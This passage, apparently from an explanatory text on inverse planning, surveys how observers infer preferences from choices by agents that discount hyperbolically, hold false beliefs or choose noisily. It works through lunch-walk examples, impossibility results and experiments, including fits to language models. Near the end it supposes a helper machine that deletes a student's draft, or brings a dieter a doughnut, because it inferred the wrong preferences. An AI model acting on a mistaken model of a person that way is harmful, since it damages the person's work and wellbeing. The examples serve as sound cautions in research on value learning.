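Even a small grid can be useful. The online book applies one to a person who has ten days to finish a task. Doing the work lowers utility by 1, and each day of waiting reduces the eventual reward by 0.1. The observer doesn't know the reward (eight possible values, from 0.5 to 8), the noise parameter (five values) or k (five values, from 0 to 4). All the discounters are Naive, so there are 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 candidates. A second observer assumes k is 0, which leaves 40 candidates.

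The person waits until the last opportunity to do the work. An agent that doesn't discount should start at once if the reward is worth the effort, so the second observer takes each day of waiting as a sign that the person doesn't care about the task. With two days left, this observer puts the probability that the person will do the work at the last minute at 0.005. The observer who allows for discounting puts it at about 0.2, which is still low because the 200 candidates include non-discounters who don't want the reward and discounters too impatient to do the work even on the last day.

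Once the person does the work, the second observer has to conclude that the reward matters a great deal and that the person's choices are extremely noisy, because they missed a good option day after day. The first observer also raises the estimate of the reward, but barely changes the estimate of noise.

In slides for their talk, Evans and colleagues consider a person who promises a friend comments on a paper, faces a small penalty each day the promise goes unkept, and does nothing for the remaining seven days. Someone who didn't discount and chose without noise would either help promptly or never promise. Both observers infer that the person places a low value on helping, but the one who allows for discounting infers a higher value, since impatience explains some of the delay. The observer who rules out discounting again has to infer that the person's choices are very noisy.

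### Two walks to lunch

Evans and colleagues first apply their full model to Alice's walk, which ends at the second doughnut shop. They assume that she knows which restaurants are open and that the two doughnut shops are equally good. The model can then explain her walk only if her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist a doughnut when she reaches the shop.

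The illustrative numbers from Alice's walk show how wide that band is. Keep k at 1, the doughnut at 10 on arrival and −6 afterwards, and the café at 2 on arrival, and let v be the café's later benefit, which was 16 before. With almost no noise, Alice sets out for the café instead of the nearer doughnut shop if

2/6 + v/7 > 1.83

so v must be above 10.5. At the door of the second shop she gives in if

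2/3 + v/4 < 7

so v must be below 25.3. Every value in between produces exactly the same walk. In total, the café is then worth between 12.5 and 27.3 to her, compared with 4 for the doughnut. If Alice is Naive, an observer who knows the other numbers can be sure that she prefers the café but not how strongly.

The second example is the long route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. The observer doesn't know whether the walker knew this. The walker might be avoiding temptation, like Beth, or wandering at random, or hoping for noodles, like Carla.The possibility of a false belief ties two unknowns together. In Carla's case, where nobody discounts, let N be the value of noodles and p her confidence that the shop is open. The detour is worth making if

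p(N − 0.3) + (1 − p) × 17.3 > 17.5

which simplifies to p(N − 17.6) > 0.2. For noodles worth 20, this is the one-in-twelve threshold from before. If she values them at 18, she needs 50%, and below 17.8 even certainty wouldn't send her that way. The walk can only rule out combinations of the two.

Evans and colleagues find a similar pattern when they let the walker's confidence that the shop is open range from under 1% to certainty. If the walker was confident, the walk is most plausible when noodles have a high utility. The walk is equally likely whatever the utility of noodles if the walker thought the shop was closed, so it doesn't change the observer's opinion of that utility.

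If the walker is avoiding temptation, the linked unknowns are the café's utility and k. When the café's utility is low, no value of k explains the walk well, because the walker would simply have gone to the nearer doughnut shop. When it is very high relative to k, the walker could have taken the short route without giving in. The good explanations therefore form a *ridge*, a band of combinations along which a higher café utility goes with steeper discounting. Beth's illustrative numbers give these limits, again with almost no noise:

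| k | Later benefit of the café | Total utility of the café |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 to 12.5 | 12.8 to 14.5 |
| 1 | 14.3 to 25.3 | 16.3 to 27.3 |
| 2 | 17.2 to 53.2 | 19.2 to 55.2 |

Below about k = 0.36, no café utility makes a Sophisticated agent take the long route. The table also shows that a coarse grid can mislead. An observer who tried only 10, 15 and 20 as later benefits would wrongly conclude that no agent with k = 0.5 walks this way.

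All along the ridge, the café's total value is far higher than the doughnut's, which is 4. So if the walker really is avoiding temptation, the observer can be unsure about both k and how strongly the walker prefers the café, but have little doubt that the walker does prefer it.

### Doughnuts twice, the café once

In their last example, Evans and colleagues give the model three lunches by the same agent. The agent eats doughnuts in the first and third, on maps with changes that include a closed road and a new doughnut branch. The second is Beth's walk, with the long route to the café. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (95% interval ± 0.05) that the agent prefers the café, although counting meals would suggest a preference for doughnuts. People who saw the same three lunches also leaned slightly towards the café.

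This conclusion is weak. If the café and the doughnut shops have the same range of possible utilities, the probability that the agent prefers the café starts at 0.5, and three lunches raise it only to 0.59. The direction of the change is more striking than its size, because the same model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. That version has to attribute the second lunch to noise, and a noisy agent could eat almost anything next time, so its predictions of later choices are vague.

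The second lunch separates the explanations. A preference for doughnuts easily explains the other two lunches, but someone with that preference would take the long walk to the café only by mistake. The more prior probability the observer gives to very noisy agents, the more plausible that mistake becomes. Evans and colleagues report that the 0.59 figure rises as they lower the prior probability of high noise, just as ruling out α = 0.1 strengthened the case for hyperbolic discounting in the euro example.

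As a rough upper limit, halving the prior odds of the very noisy agents would raise the probability of a preference for the café from 0.59 to 0.74. A rise that large would require very noisy doughnut-lovers to make up all of the remaining 0.41, and no very noisy agents to prefer the café. The true effect should be smaller, since some noisy candidates do prefer the café and would lose weight too.

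However, the ridge between utility and k, which Evans and colleagues plot for the second walk alone, limits how strongly that walk can support a preference for the café. The posterior for "Sophisticated and prefers the café" depends on the average likelihood of all such agents, and those off the ridge would probably not have taken this walk. In Beth's case, suppose the prior for the café's later benefit is uniform between 0 and 30. Then 6% of the range produces her walk when k is 0.5, and 37% does when k is 1. If the range ran to 100 instead, those shares would fall to 2% and 11%. The same utilities and k must also explain the two doughnut lunches, which narrows the possibilities further. A noisy agent, by contrast, rarely takes any particular walk but has some chance of taking this one whatever its utilities are.

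The figure of 0.59 therefore depends on both the lunches and the priors, and a different but equally reasonable set of ranges would give a different number. It also depends on which agents are considered. Each candidate's utilities stay the same from one lunch to the next, so none of them likes variety for its own sake, though someone who eats doughnuts twice and then goes to a café might well like it.

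"Prefers" also has a specific meaning here, which is that the café gives the agent more total utility before discounting. Someone who thinks the agent's wishes at the doughnut shop's door should count equally could accept the whole posterior and still dispute that the agent prefers the café.

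## Checking whether the choices can settle the answer

Some wide posteriors narrow with more data, but watching Alice repeat her walk to the second doughnut shop a hundred times would not narrow the range of 10.5 to 25.3 for the café's later benefit. A new map would help, because if the café were one step beyond the doughnut shop instead of two, she would give in only if the benefit were below 18.

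*Identifiability* means that unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation. Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding 5 to every utility doesn't change the choices, and neither does doubling every utility while halving α. Ambiguity is a problem when two explanations fit all the data but differ on what the agent wants.

### Any preference can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the best case for an observer, who knows the environment perfectly and also knows the agent's whole *policy*, which is what it would do in every possible situation. The observer then only has to explain the policy by splitting it into a utility function and a *planner*, which here means any rule that turns a utility function into a policy.

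Take a smoker whose policy includes lighting up most mornings and buying nicotine patches every January. At least three pairs produce exactly this policy:

- Fully rational: the smoker gets a utility of 1 from whatever the policy prescribes in each situation and 0 from anything else, and always picks the option with the highest utility.
- Fully anti-rational: the smoker gets −1 from whatever the policy prescribes and 0 from anything else, and always picks the option with the lowest utility.
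- Indifferent: the smoker values everything at 0, and the planner produces this policy whatever the utility function is.

The indifferent planner would produce the same policy with any other utility function. This is enough to prove Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for every policy and every utility function, some planner produces that policy from that utility function.

The softmax rule has the same weakness. Its probabilities depend on α times U, so reversing the sign of both leaves the probabilities unchanged. A colleague who values soup at 1 and has α = 1 picks soup with probability 0.73, and so does a colleague who values soup at −1 and has α = −1. The observer in the canteen never considered the second colleague, because the model restricted α to non-negative values.

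Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less artificial example. A poker player holds a full house and can lose only if her opponent has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have gone by the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he would. The two utility functions are exact opposites in this hand, and each is paired with a sensible way of judging the cards.

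Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017) to the problem of helping an agent whose preferences could be anything. Whatever the helper does, some utility function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. For example, suppose a helper must decide whether to buy the smoker cigarettes. The smoker values one outcome at 1 and the other at −1, but the helper doesn't know which is which. The wrong decision loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever outcome the smoker prefers, and no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

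### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out these contrived ones if simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Armstrong and Mindermann use this measure and find that the contrived explanations are among the simplest.

If a planner and utility function fit the policy, running the planner on the utility function produces the policy, so the pair amounts to a program for it. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The contrived pairs come close to that minimum because each consists of that program plus a few lines, such as an instruction to give a utility of 1 to whatever the program does. The anti-rational pair needs only a couple more minus signs.

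The minus signs can also be added to the true explanation. Reversing the true utility function, and adding a step to the planner that reverses it back, adds almost nothing to the explanation's length. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the smoker really values from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the contrived ones, so choosing the simplest pair would give a wrong answer. The true pair has to specify, for example, exactly how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the shift seems smaller for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because the policy already contains all those quirks, and its shortest program may well work by running something like the true planner on something like the true utility function. In that case the true pair would be about as short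 as the contrived ones.

But a tie is not enough to identify the true pair. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a pair's probability, so a pair that is ten bits shorter than another starts with odds of about a thousand to one in its favour. No observation can change those odds, because every pair fits all the behaviour equally well.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair still scores well when the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the utility function to be about equally complex excludes all three contrived pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the rational pair in the rest.

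### Assumptions that break the tie

To choose between the pairs, the observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and behaviour alone can't supply them. Evans and colleagues make several in their lunch model. The agents choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the anti-rational agent. They miss the best choice only because of false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and noise, which rules out the indifferent planner. They assign utilities to restaurants and steps, and these utilities stay the same from one lunch to the next, which rules out a utility of 1 for whatever the agent does.

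People constantly make such assumptions about each other. They often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions. But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller (1984), who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky (1974), whose participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

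Inverse planning can still work despite this, because nobody seriously considers every possible planner. But much of the answer comes from the observer's assumptions. For example, buying nicotine patches is evidence of wanting to quit smoking only if people usually buy products for their intended purpose.

### When only the utilities are unknown

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study an observer whose strong assumptions about the planner are all correct. The observer sees the whole policy and already knows the environment, the agent's discount function, its noise parameter and whether it is Naive or Sophisticated. Only the utility function is unknown. They assume that the environment is *episodic*, meaning that every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic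 weights can add up to an infinite total over an endless future.

In their example, joining a gym gives an agent a utility of −1, exercising gives −16, and the benefits one step later give 30. Going home gives 0, and k is 1. Before joining, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the agent is inside the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The Naive agent therefore joins and then goes home, while the Sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* agent, which joins and exercises because it sticks to the plan it made at the start.

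They prove that the policy of a Naive or Sophisticated agent determines its utilities only up to a form of *potential shaping*. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state, where each value includes the discounted future. If every action inside the gym became worth 5 more, the agent would choose between them as before. An observer can therefore shift all the values in each state by any amount, then work backwards from the final step to find utilities that produce the shifted values. The utility functions found this way are the only ones that fit the policy perfectly.

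These shifts don't matter for an exponential discounter, because the same behaviour is best under every utility function that fits the choices, but they can reverse what is good for a hyperbolic discounter. Let Dev be the Naive gym-goer from the example. Ella, whose numbers are illustrative, enjoys joining the gym and exercising, but has a bad knee that hurts afterwards.

| | Dev | Ella |
|---|---|---|
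| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 4 |
| After-effects | 30 | −10 |
| Value of exercising, from inside the gym | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | 4 − 10/2 = −1 |
| Value of joining | 1 | 1 |
| Exercise and after-effects without discounting | 14 | −6 |

Joining is worth 1 to Dev because he expects to exercise, and 1 to Ella because she likes joining and expects to go home. At every level of noise, Dev and Ella are equally likely to join and equally likely to leave without exercising. An adviser who cares about all times equally should urge Dev to exercise and Ella to stop, but could not tell which was which from their choices at this gym, however long they were observed.

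Outside knowledge sometimes helps the observer tell Ella and Dev apart. If the observer knows that joining costs everyone 1, a Naive Ella would usually stay at home, so her behaviour would differ from Dev's. But if both are Sophisticated, each expects to leave without exercising, so joining is worth −1 to both and knowing the fee doesn't help.

A new kind of offer would tell them apart in either case. Suppose each could sign up for a session seven steps from now that they couldn't later skip. Signing up is worth −16/8 + 30/9 = 1.33 to Dev and 4/8 − 10/9 = −0.61 to Ella, so he would tend to accept and she would tend to refuse.

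Skalse and Abate prove that the problem in the gym example arises in nearly every episodic environment. For each utility function, there is another that produces the same observed policy but implies different best behaviour for an exponential discounter. The environment only needs one state before the end that the agent's actions can make more or less likely. The proof assumes that the exponential discounter and the observed agent give the next step different weights. If those weights are equal but the discount functions differ at some longer delay that can occur, the problem still arises in at least one environment.

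These theorems show that a misleading partner exists, but not that it is plausible. Ella's utilities are unusual for a gym-goer, and a sensible prior would favour Dev's. With doughnuts, though, pleasure followed by regret is typical. Observers usually infer an impatient agent's preferences to work out what would be best for it, setting aside its impatience, and the ambiguity matters for that purpose. It doesn't matter for predicting what the agent will do next in the same environment.

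### What the finishing date reveals

The observer of the ten-day task took last-minute work as a sign of impatience, which assumed that the work was equally unpleasant every day. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, drop this assumption. Each day, their agent learns how pleasant or unpleasant the task would be that day, then either does it or waits. These daily values all come from the same distribution, which the agent knows but the observer doesn't. The agent uses beta-delta discounting, and the observer sees the exact probability that the agent finishes on each day.

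In this model, someone who hasn't yet done the task never becomes less likely to do it as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove that, conversely, an agent with any β and δ, whether Sophisticated or fully Naive, can produce exactly any pattern of daily probabilities that never falls, given the right distribution of costs. An observer who sees only finishing dates therefore learns nothing about the agent's impatience or self-knowledge.

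An example with made-up numbers shows how this happens. Two people must each file a form today or tomorrow. For the patient person, filing takes 1, 5 or 6 units of effort on any given day, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The average is 4.25, so this person files today only if it takes 1 unit. The other person is present-biased, with β = 0.5, and filing takes them 1, 4 or 10 units with the same probabilities. The average is 4.75, which counts as about 2.38 when it is a day away, so this person also files today only if it takes 1 unit. Both therefore file today with probability one quarter. The patient person waits because tomorrow will probably be no worse, while the present-biased person waits because tomorrow's effort counts for half as much.

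Heidhues and Strack give a more realistic example with a parking fine that is due in 30 days. One driver has β = 1, the other has β = 0.8, and their costs follow slightly different versions of the same bell-like curve with a long tail. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day. If they haven't paid before the last day, each has a just over 73% chance of paying then, so a rush at the deadline isn't a reliable sign of present bias.

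Researchers usually deal with this by assuming a convenient shape for the distribution of payoffs. Heidhues and Strack tested this approach on an agent with no present bias, five days to finish a task, and payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution. They gave the analyst the exact finishing probabilities, the true δ, and the true mean and standard deviation of the payoffs. The analyst's estimate of β should have been 1, but it was about 0.82 when the analyst assumed a normal distribution, 0.76 with a logistic one, 0.63 with a Laplace one and 0.56 with an extreme-value one. The normal distribution fitted the probabilities so closely that the analyst would have no reason to suspect a mistake. In a variant with a true β of 0.9, the estimates got worse as the number of days increased.

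It helps if the observer also learns each day how much the agent would pay to keep the option of doing the task later, because waiting for a good day then begins to look different from putting off a bad one. As the days run out, the value of that option drops quickly for an agent waiting for a good day and more slowly for a present-biased agent. In the five-day example, these extra data still allow any β between 0.82 and 1.28, even with δ fixed at its true value of 1. With 20 days, they narrow β to a small range if the observer already knows δ, but a β of 0.84 remains possible if the observer doesn't.

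### Doubts that look like impatience

So far the observer has known what the agent believes about the future. If those beliefs are uncertain too, a perfectly patient agent can look like a hyperbolic discounter. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains an argument that Sozou published in 1998. Suppose something may destroy a promised payment before it arrives, at a constant rate λ. The payment survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). A patient person who knows λ should multiply the payment by this probability, which is exponential discounting.

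Usually the person doesn't know λ. Suppose their belief about it is an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are the most plausible and very high ones are unlikely. The expected probability of survival is then an average over all possible rates:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic weight. The curve flattens at long delays because a payment that lasts a long time probably faces a low rate of loss.

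With k = 0.1 per day, the patient doubter makes the same two choices as the hyperbolic discounter in the euro example: €20 today over €30 in 10 days, and €30 in 40 days over €20 in 30 days. Their choices differ if the observer asks again on day 30. By then the doubter has seen the payments survive for 30 days, which is evidence of a low rate. By Bayes' rule, the mean of the doubter's belief about the rate falls from k to k/(1 + 30k), or from 0.1 to 0.025. The €30, now 10 days away, is worth 30/(1 + 0.025 × 10) = €24 to the doubter, who therefore waits for it. The hyperbolic discounter still values it at €15 and takes the €20.

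The doubter has kept to the original plan because the ratio between the later payments has not changed. They were worth €6 and €5 on day 0, and they are worth €24 and €20 on day 30. The test works only if the observer follows up the original promise. If the choice on day 30 depended on a new promise that the doubter knew nothing about, the doubter would go back to choosing the €20.

Doubt and impatience can also occur together. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat doubt about whether someone will keep a promise as a discount added to pure time preference. Uncertainty can hide impatience too. In an experiment by Reddinger (2025), workers divided about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. They showed far greater present bias when the consequence of the choice was certain.

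### Forecasts that look like impatience

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, consider a patient agent who is sure of getting a reward but unsure how good it will be. The agent imagines the reward and estimates its utility. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and the variance of the noise is proportional to the delay. The agent then combines the estimate with a prior for rewards of that kind, using Bayes' rule, which moves noisier estimates further towards the prior. In the simplest case, the prior has a mean of zero, and a reward of utility u at delay t seems on average to be worth u/(1 + kt), where k is now the variance of one period's noise divided by the variance of the prior.

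One of their examples is a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Swerving now would cost 2, and hitting the hole will cost 4. The average pothole costs only 1, and at this distance the noise in the driver's perception has nine times the variance of the prior. The average driver therefore expects a cost of 1 + (4 − 1)/(1 + 9) = 1.3 and drives on. An observer who could see the hole clearly might conclude that the driver doesn't care about damage a few seconds away.

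Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist" who fits a discount function to these agents' choices will recover the curve 1/(1 + kt), although the agents don't discount. Asking the agents again later doesn't expose the mistake, because they still choose as if they discounted. On day 30 they judge the €20 accurately but the €30 still imprecisely, so with k = 0.1 they value the €30 at €15 on average and usually take the €20.

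Better information might reveal whether people seem impatient only because they forecast badly, since it should make such people more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which monkeys discounted by about 10% a second in an abstract computer task but very little in a similar task that resembled foraging. In another study, people who had an extra hour to think about how to divide up some work chose more patiently. The monkey study is better evidence, because an hour's wait might also weaken a temptation. The distinction affects how to help, because information would improve the choices of someone who forecasts badly, while a person with a real self-control problem might need a way to restrict their later options.

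### A checklist of data that help

Four kinds of data can separate explanations that ordinary choices leave tied:

| Data | What they help to separate |
|---|---|
| The same choice again as time passes | Doubt about a payment from present bias |
| Choices to commit oneself, and predictions of one's own choices | Sophisticated agents from Naive ones and from poor forecasters |
| Choices where the observer knows what the agent knows | Preferences from false beliefs |
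| Comparisons of partial trajectories | Preferences from beliefs about what happens next |

Repeating a choice is less conclusive than the euro example suggests, because people learn things in thirty days. Someone who planned to wait for the €30 may take the €20 because the car has broken down. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that when people can learn new information between choices, an observer can reject time consistency for a broad class of preferences only if the later ranking of two options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Such reversals are rare. The observer can test time consistency better by also learning how much each option is worth to the person in money or some other common unit. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) describes testing models of time-inconsistent choice on observed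 choices as very challenging, but derives exact tests for a general model when the observer has more than one sequence of choices from the same agent.

Within the beta-delta model, someone who pays for a commitment that removes a future option must be time-inconsistent and at least partly aware of it, but a refusal to pay is harder to interpret, because the person might be patient, Naive, a poor forecaster or even Sophisticated. In Heidhues and Strack's task, a Sophisticated and present-biased agent never wants an earlier deadline, because each extra day is another chance that the task will be less of a burden.

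Asking people to predict their own choices measures self-knowledge more directly. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran a three-day online experiment and based their main analysis on 80 participants. Participants chose how many typing jobs to do that day and on later days at five rates of pay, and they predicted some of their later choices. Everyone received all their pay on the third day, so they could do work immediately for pay in the future. The researchers could therefore estimate present bias for effort and for money separately, whereas earlier experiments had to assume that the two biases were equal.

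For the same pay, participants agreed to do about 14% more typing on a future day than on the day they were choosing. They predicted a gap about three quarters as large. Cerrone and colleagues estimated that β for effort was between 0.70 and 0.79, and that participants expected their own β to be between 0.80 and 0.88, which makes participants partly naive about their present bias. For money, β was close to 1. The evidence of present bias over effort is stronger than the evidence of naivety, because the difference between the actual and predicted gaps was not statistically significant in the simpler analysis. The estimates of β also rely on an assumed formula for how tiring the work becomes, and excluding the participants who gave the most inconsistent answers may have affected these estimates.

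To separate preferences from false beliefs, an observer can tell the agent the facts or wait until the agent obviously knows them. The less confident Carla was that the noodle shop was open, the more she must have valued noodles to make the detour. If a friend phones her from inside the open shop, she is certain it is open, so a detour shows that she values noodles at more than 17.8. The poker player's motives would likewise become clear if she played a hand knowing her opponent's cards. This method works only if the agent believes what it is told and the observer is right about what the agent knows.

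A *partial trajectory* is a short piece of behaviour, such as a few steps of a walk. An observer can show someone two partial trajectories and ask which is better. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. One partial trajectory shows the robot taking a step left, and the other shows it taking two steps on the ordinary route. A person who wrongly believes that the grid's left edge connects to its right edge will prefer the step left. An observer who assumes that the person knows the map will infer that they value being at the left edge.

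Marklund and Van Roy avoid this mistake by scoring each clip as the utility gained during it plus the value the person expects from its last square onwards. The mistaken belief about the map then affects only the expected value. If two clips end on the same square, that value is the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on the utilities. Once the utilities are known, comparing clips that end on different squares shows what the person expects to happen next.

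They prove that utilities recovered in this way match the person's actual preferences even when the person's beliefs are wrong. The proof assumes that the person uses the same assumptions about how events will continue when judging every clip, and that where a clip ends has no lasting effect on the imagined future. It also assumes that the person weighs all times almost equally, so it doesn't cover a hyperbolic discounter, whose false beliefs could still be mistaken for impatience, or the reverse.

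## Finding a wrong model of the agent and adding other limits

Most of the ambiguities described so far arise even when the observer's model includes an agent that works like the real one. The model is *misspecified* if it includes no such agent. More data can then make the observer more confident in a wrong answer, as with the smoker.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss how an observer can be wrong about an agent's actions, information and plans. In their example of a mistake about actions, someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back. A program that learns values from video has to label the blow before it can learn from it. If it labels the blow an action, it will treat it as evidence of what the pilot wants, although the blow may have been a reflex. The video doesn't show what went on in the pilot's head, so more footage won't correct the label.

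Their example about information is a person who keeps forgetting passwords. An observer whose model leaves out forgetting may infer from the resets that the person wants to reset passwords. For plans, they describe someone studying for an exam who reads course notes online most days. The exam happens offline, so the records may show only the reading, and the observer may conclude that the person reads the notes for fun.

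A wrong model can predict better than a nearly correct one. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal but wrongly expects the person to take two days off predicts only 98 correctly.

One objection is that people who work towards a goal behave differently in detail from people who enjoy the work, so a finer measure of fit would show the difference. For example, a student who only wants to pass skips the chapters that aren't on the exam. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but warn that similar hopes have failed before. They suggest checking especially the predictions that depend closely on the utility function. An obvious one here is whether the person continues the task after day 100.

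### A helper that offers the doughnut

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) shows how a wrong model of an agent can lead to harmful help. The agents in this study have a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2, each with its own utilities and discount rate.

The example is a dieter who can have a doughnut or a kale smoothie. System 1 gives the doughnut a utility of 1 and the kale 0. System 2 gives the doughnut −1 and the kale 1. The dieter can override system 1, but the effort reduces utility by ψ times what system 1 loses. Choosing the kale therefore has a net utility of 1 − ψ and choosing the doughnut has −1, so the dieter takes the kale only if ψ is at most 2.

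If the dieter chooses a day ahead, the limit on ψ is higher, because system 1 discounts faster. Suppose a day's delay leaves 60% of a utility's value for system 1 and 99% for system 2. The dieter then chooses the kale if ψ is at most 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. A dieter with ψ = 3 orders kale for tomorrow and eats a doughnut today, the same reversal that hyperbolic discounting produces.

Peysakhovich placed simulated dieters with ψ = 5 on a grid containing both snacks. Those who started in the far corner took a detour around the doughnut to reach the kale, while those who started close to the doughnut ate it. Peysakhovich then fitted a rational model to many such walks, supplying it with the true discount rates. A rational agent eats a doughnut only if it likes doughnuts, so the fitted model gave the doughnut a positive utility. A helper relying on this model would bring the dieter a doughnut rather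 than nothing, even though system 2 values the doughnut at −1. Peysakhovich argues this from the fitted utilities and did not simulate the helper.

A two-system model can also be wrong in its details. Peysakhovich simulated a *naive* system 1, which values each step as if it would control all the later ones, and a *sophisticated* one, which accounts for what the dieter will actually do. When the fitted model had the right kind of system 1, it correctly found that only system 1 likes doughnuts. The sophisticated model also ranked the snacks correctly when fitted to naive dieters, but the naive model fitted to sophisticated dieters made the same mistake as the rational model.

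Calling the doughnut harmful assumes that system 2's utilities are the dieter's true ones. Once an observer accepts this assumption, a two-system model gives a clear standard of welfare. Peysakhovich considers this an advantage over hyperbolic discounting, where the observer has to decide which moment's preferences count.

### Signs that the model is wrong

Suppose someone orders lunch from the café nine times out of ten when ordering a day ahead, but buys a doughnut nine times out of ten when standing at the counter. An observer sees 50 choices made a day ahead and 50 made at the counter, and fits a softmax model with fixed preferences and no discounting. The best fit gives each option a probability of one half, so the person seems to choose at random, but anyone who knew when the order was placed could predict it 90% of the time.

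High fitted noise is therefore a reason to look for a pattern in the supposed mistakes. Real noise wouldn't depend on when the person ordered. If the observer fits the two halves separately, with α = 1, the café is ahead by 2.2 units of utility in one half and the doughnut is ahead by 2.2 in the other. Such a change between tasks is another warning, although it doesn't always mean the utilities are wrong, because someone may plan further ahead at chess than at lunch.

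A model may also fit one kind of choice well but fail on another. The observer who saw only the day-ahead orders would expect the agent to choose the café 90% of the time at the counter, and would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found a failure of this kind in language models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, they gave three language models (Gemma, Muse and Qwen) 15 sets of one-off choices, such as how to divide money with a partner. The language models also played three games against partners whose rules they knew. In one game, each player decides how many of ten tokens to contribute to a common fund. Contributions raise the players' total earnings but cost the contributor money.

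The researchers fitted a utility function with weights for the player's own money, the partner's money, inequality and the environment. For the games, they also fitted five decision parameters: softmax noise, a discount factor, the probability of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and the rate of purely random choices.

The language models seemed to value their partner's money about as much as their own in the one-off choices, but gave it almost no weight in the games. Predictions based on the one-off choices therefore underestimated what the language models themselves earned in the final round of each game. Nothing follows the final round, so short-sighted planning can't explain the error. The wording of the games might explain it, since Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way.

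The fitted weights also changed from game to game. For a language model instructed to care only about the environment, the weight on the environment should have been 1. It averaged 0.88 in the common-fund game and 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about using up a shared resource. In the one-off choices, it was 0.95.

Without refitting, fits from one game still predicted choices in the others fairly well, usually matching or beating the accuracy of an ideal planner that knew the instructed preferences. Within each game, fitting preferences and decision parameters together also predicted new scenarios better than fixing the preferences at their instructed values or assuming almost perfect planning. Better prediction doesn't show that the fit correctly separates the influence of preferences from that of decision parameters. Abels and colleagues say that joint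 estimation doesn't establish a unique division between them, as Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result would lead one to expect.

The model includes a one-step-planning parameter because a fixed discount factor can't imitate an agent that plans ahead only some of the time. Suppose that contributing means giving up 1 now to get B in the next round, and that an agent whose choices have little noise looks only one step ahead 30% of the time. It contributes 70% of the time whenever B is above 1, however large B is. An agent with a fixed discount factor δ and little noise contributes almost always if δB is above 1 and almost never if it is below. More noise makes this change more gradual, but the second agent's contribution rate still climbs towards 100% as B grows. An observer can therefore tell the two agents apart by varying B.

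### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Including a bias in the model doesn't help if it is the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

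Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, including any biases, from data. Their planner was a neural network that took a map and its rewards as input and gave the probability of each action. They could adjust the network to match the observed behaviour if they knew the rewards, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards if they already had a planner.

Doing both at once runs into the same impossibility result. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and then added one of two further assumptions:

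- The observer knows the rewards for some tasks. The network learns the planner from these tasks, and the observer then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to copy a simulated optimal agent, and the observer then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

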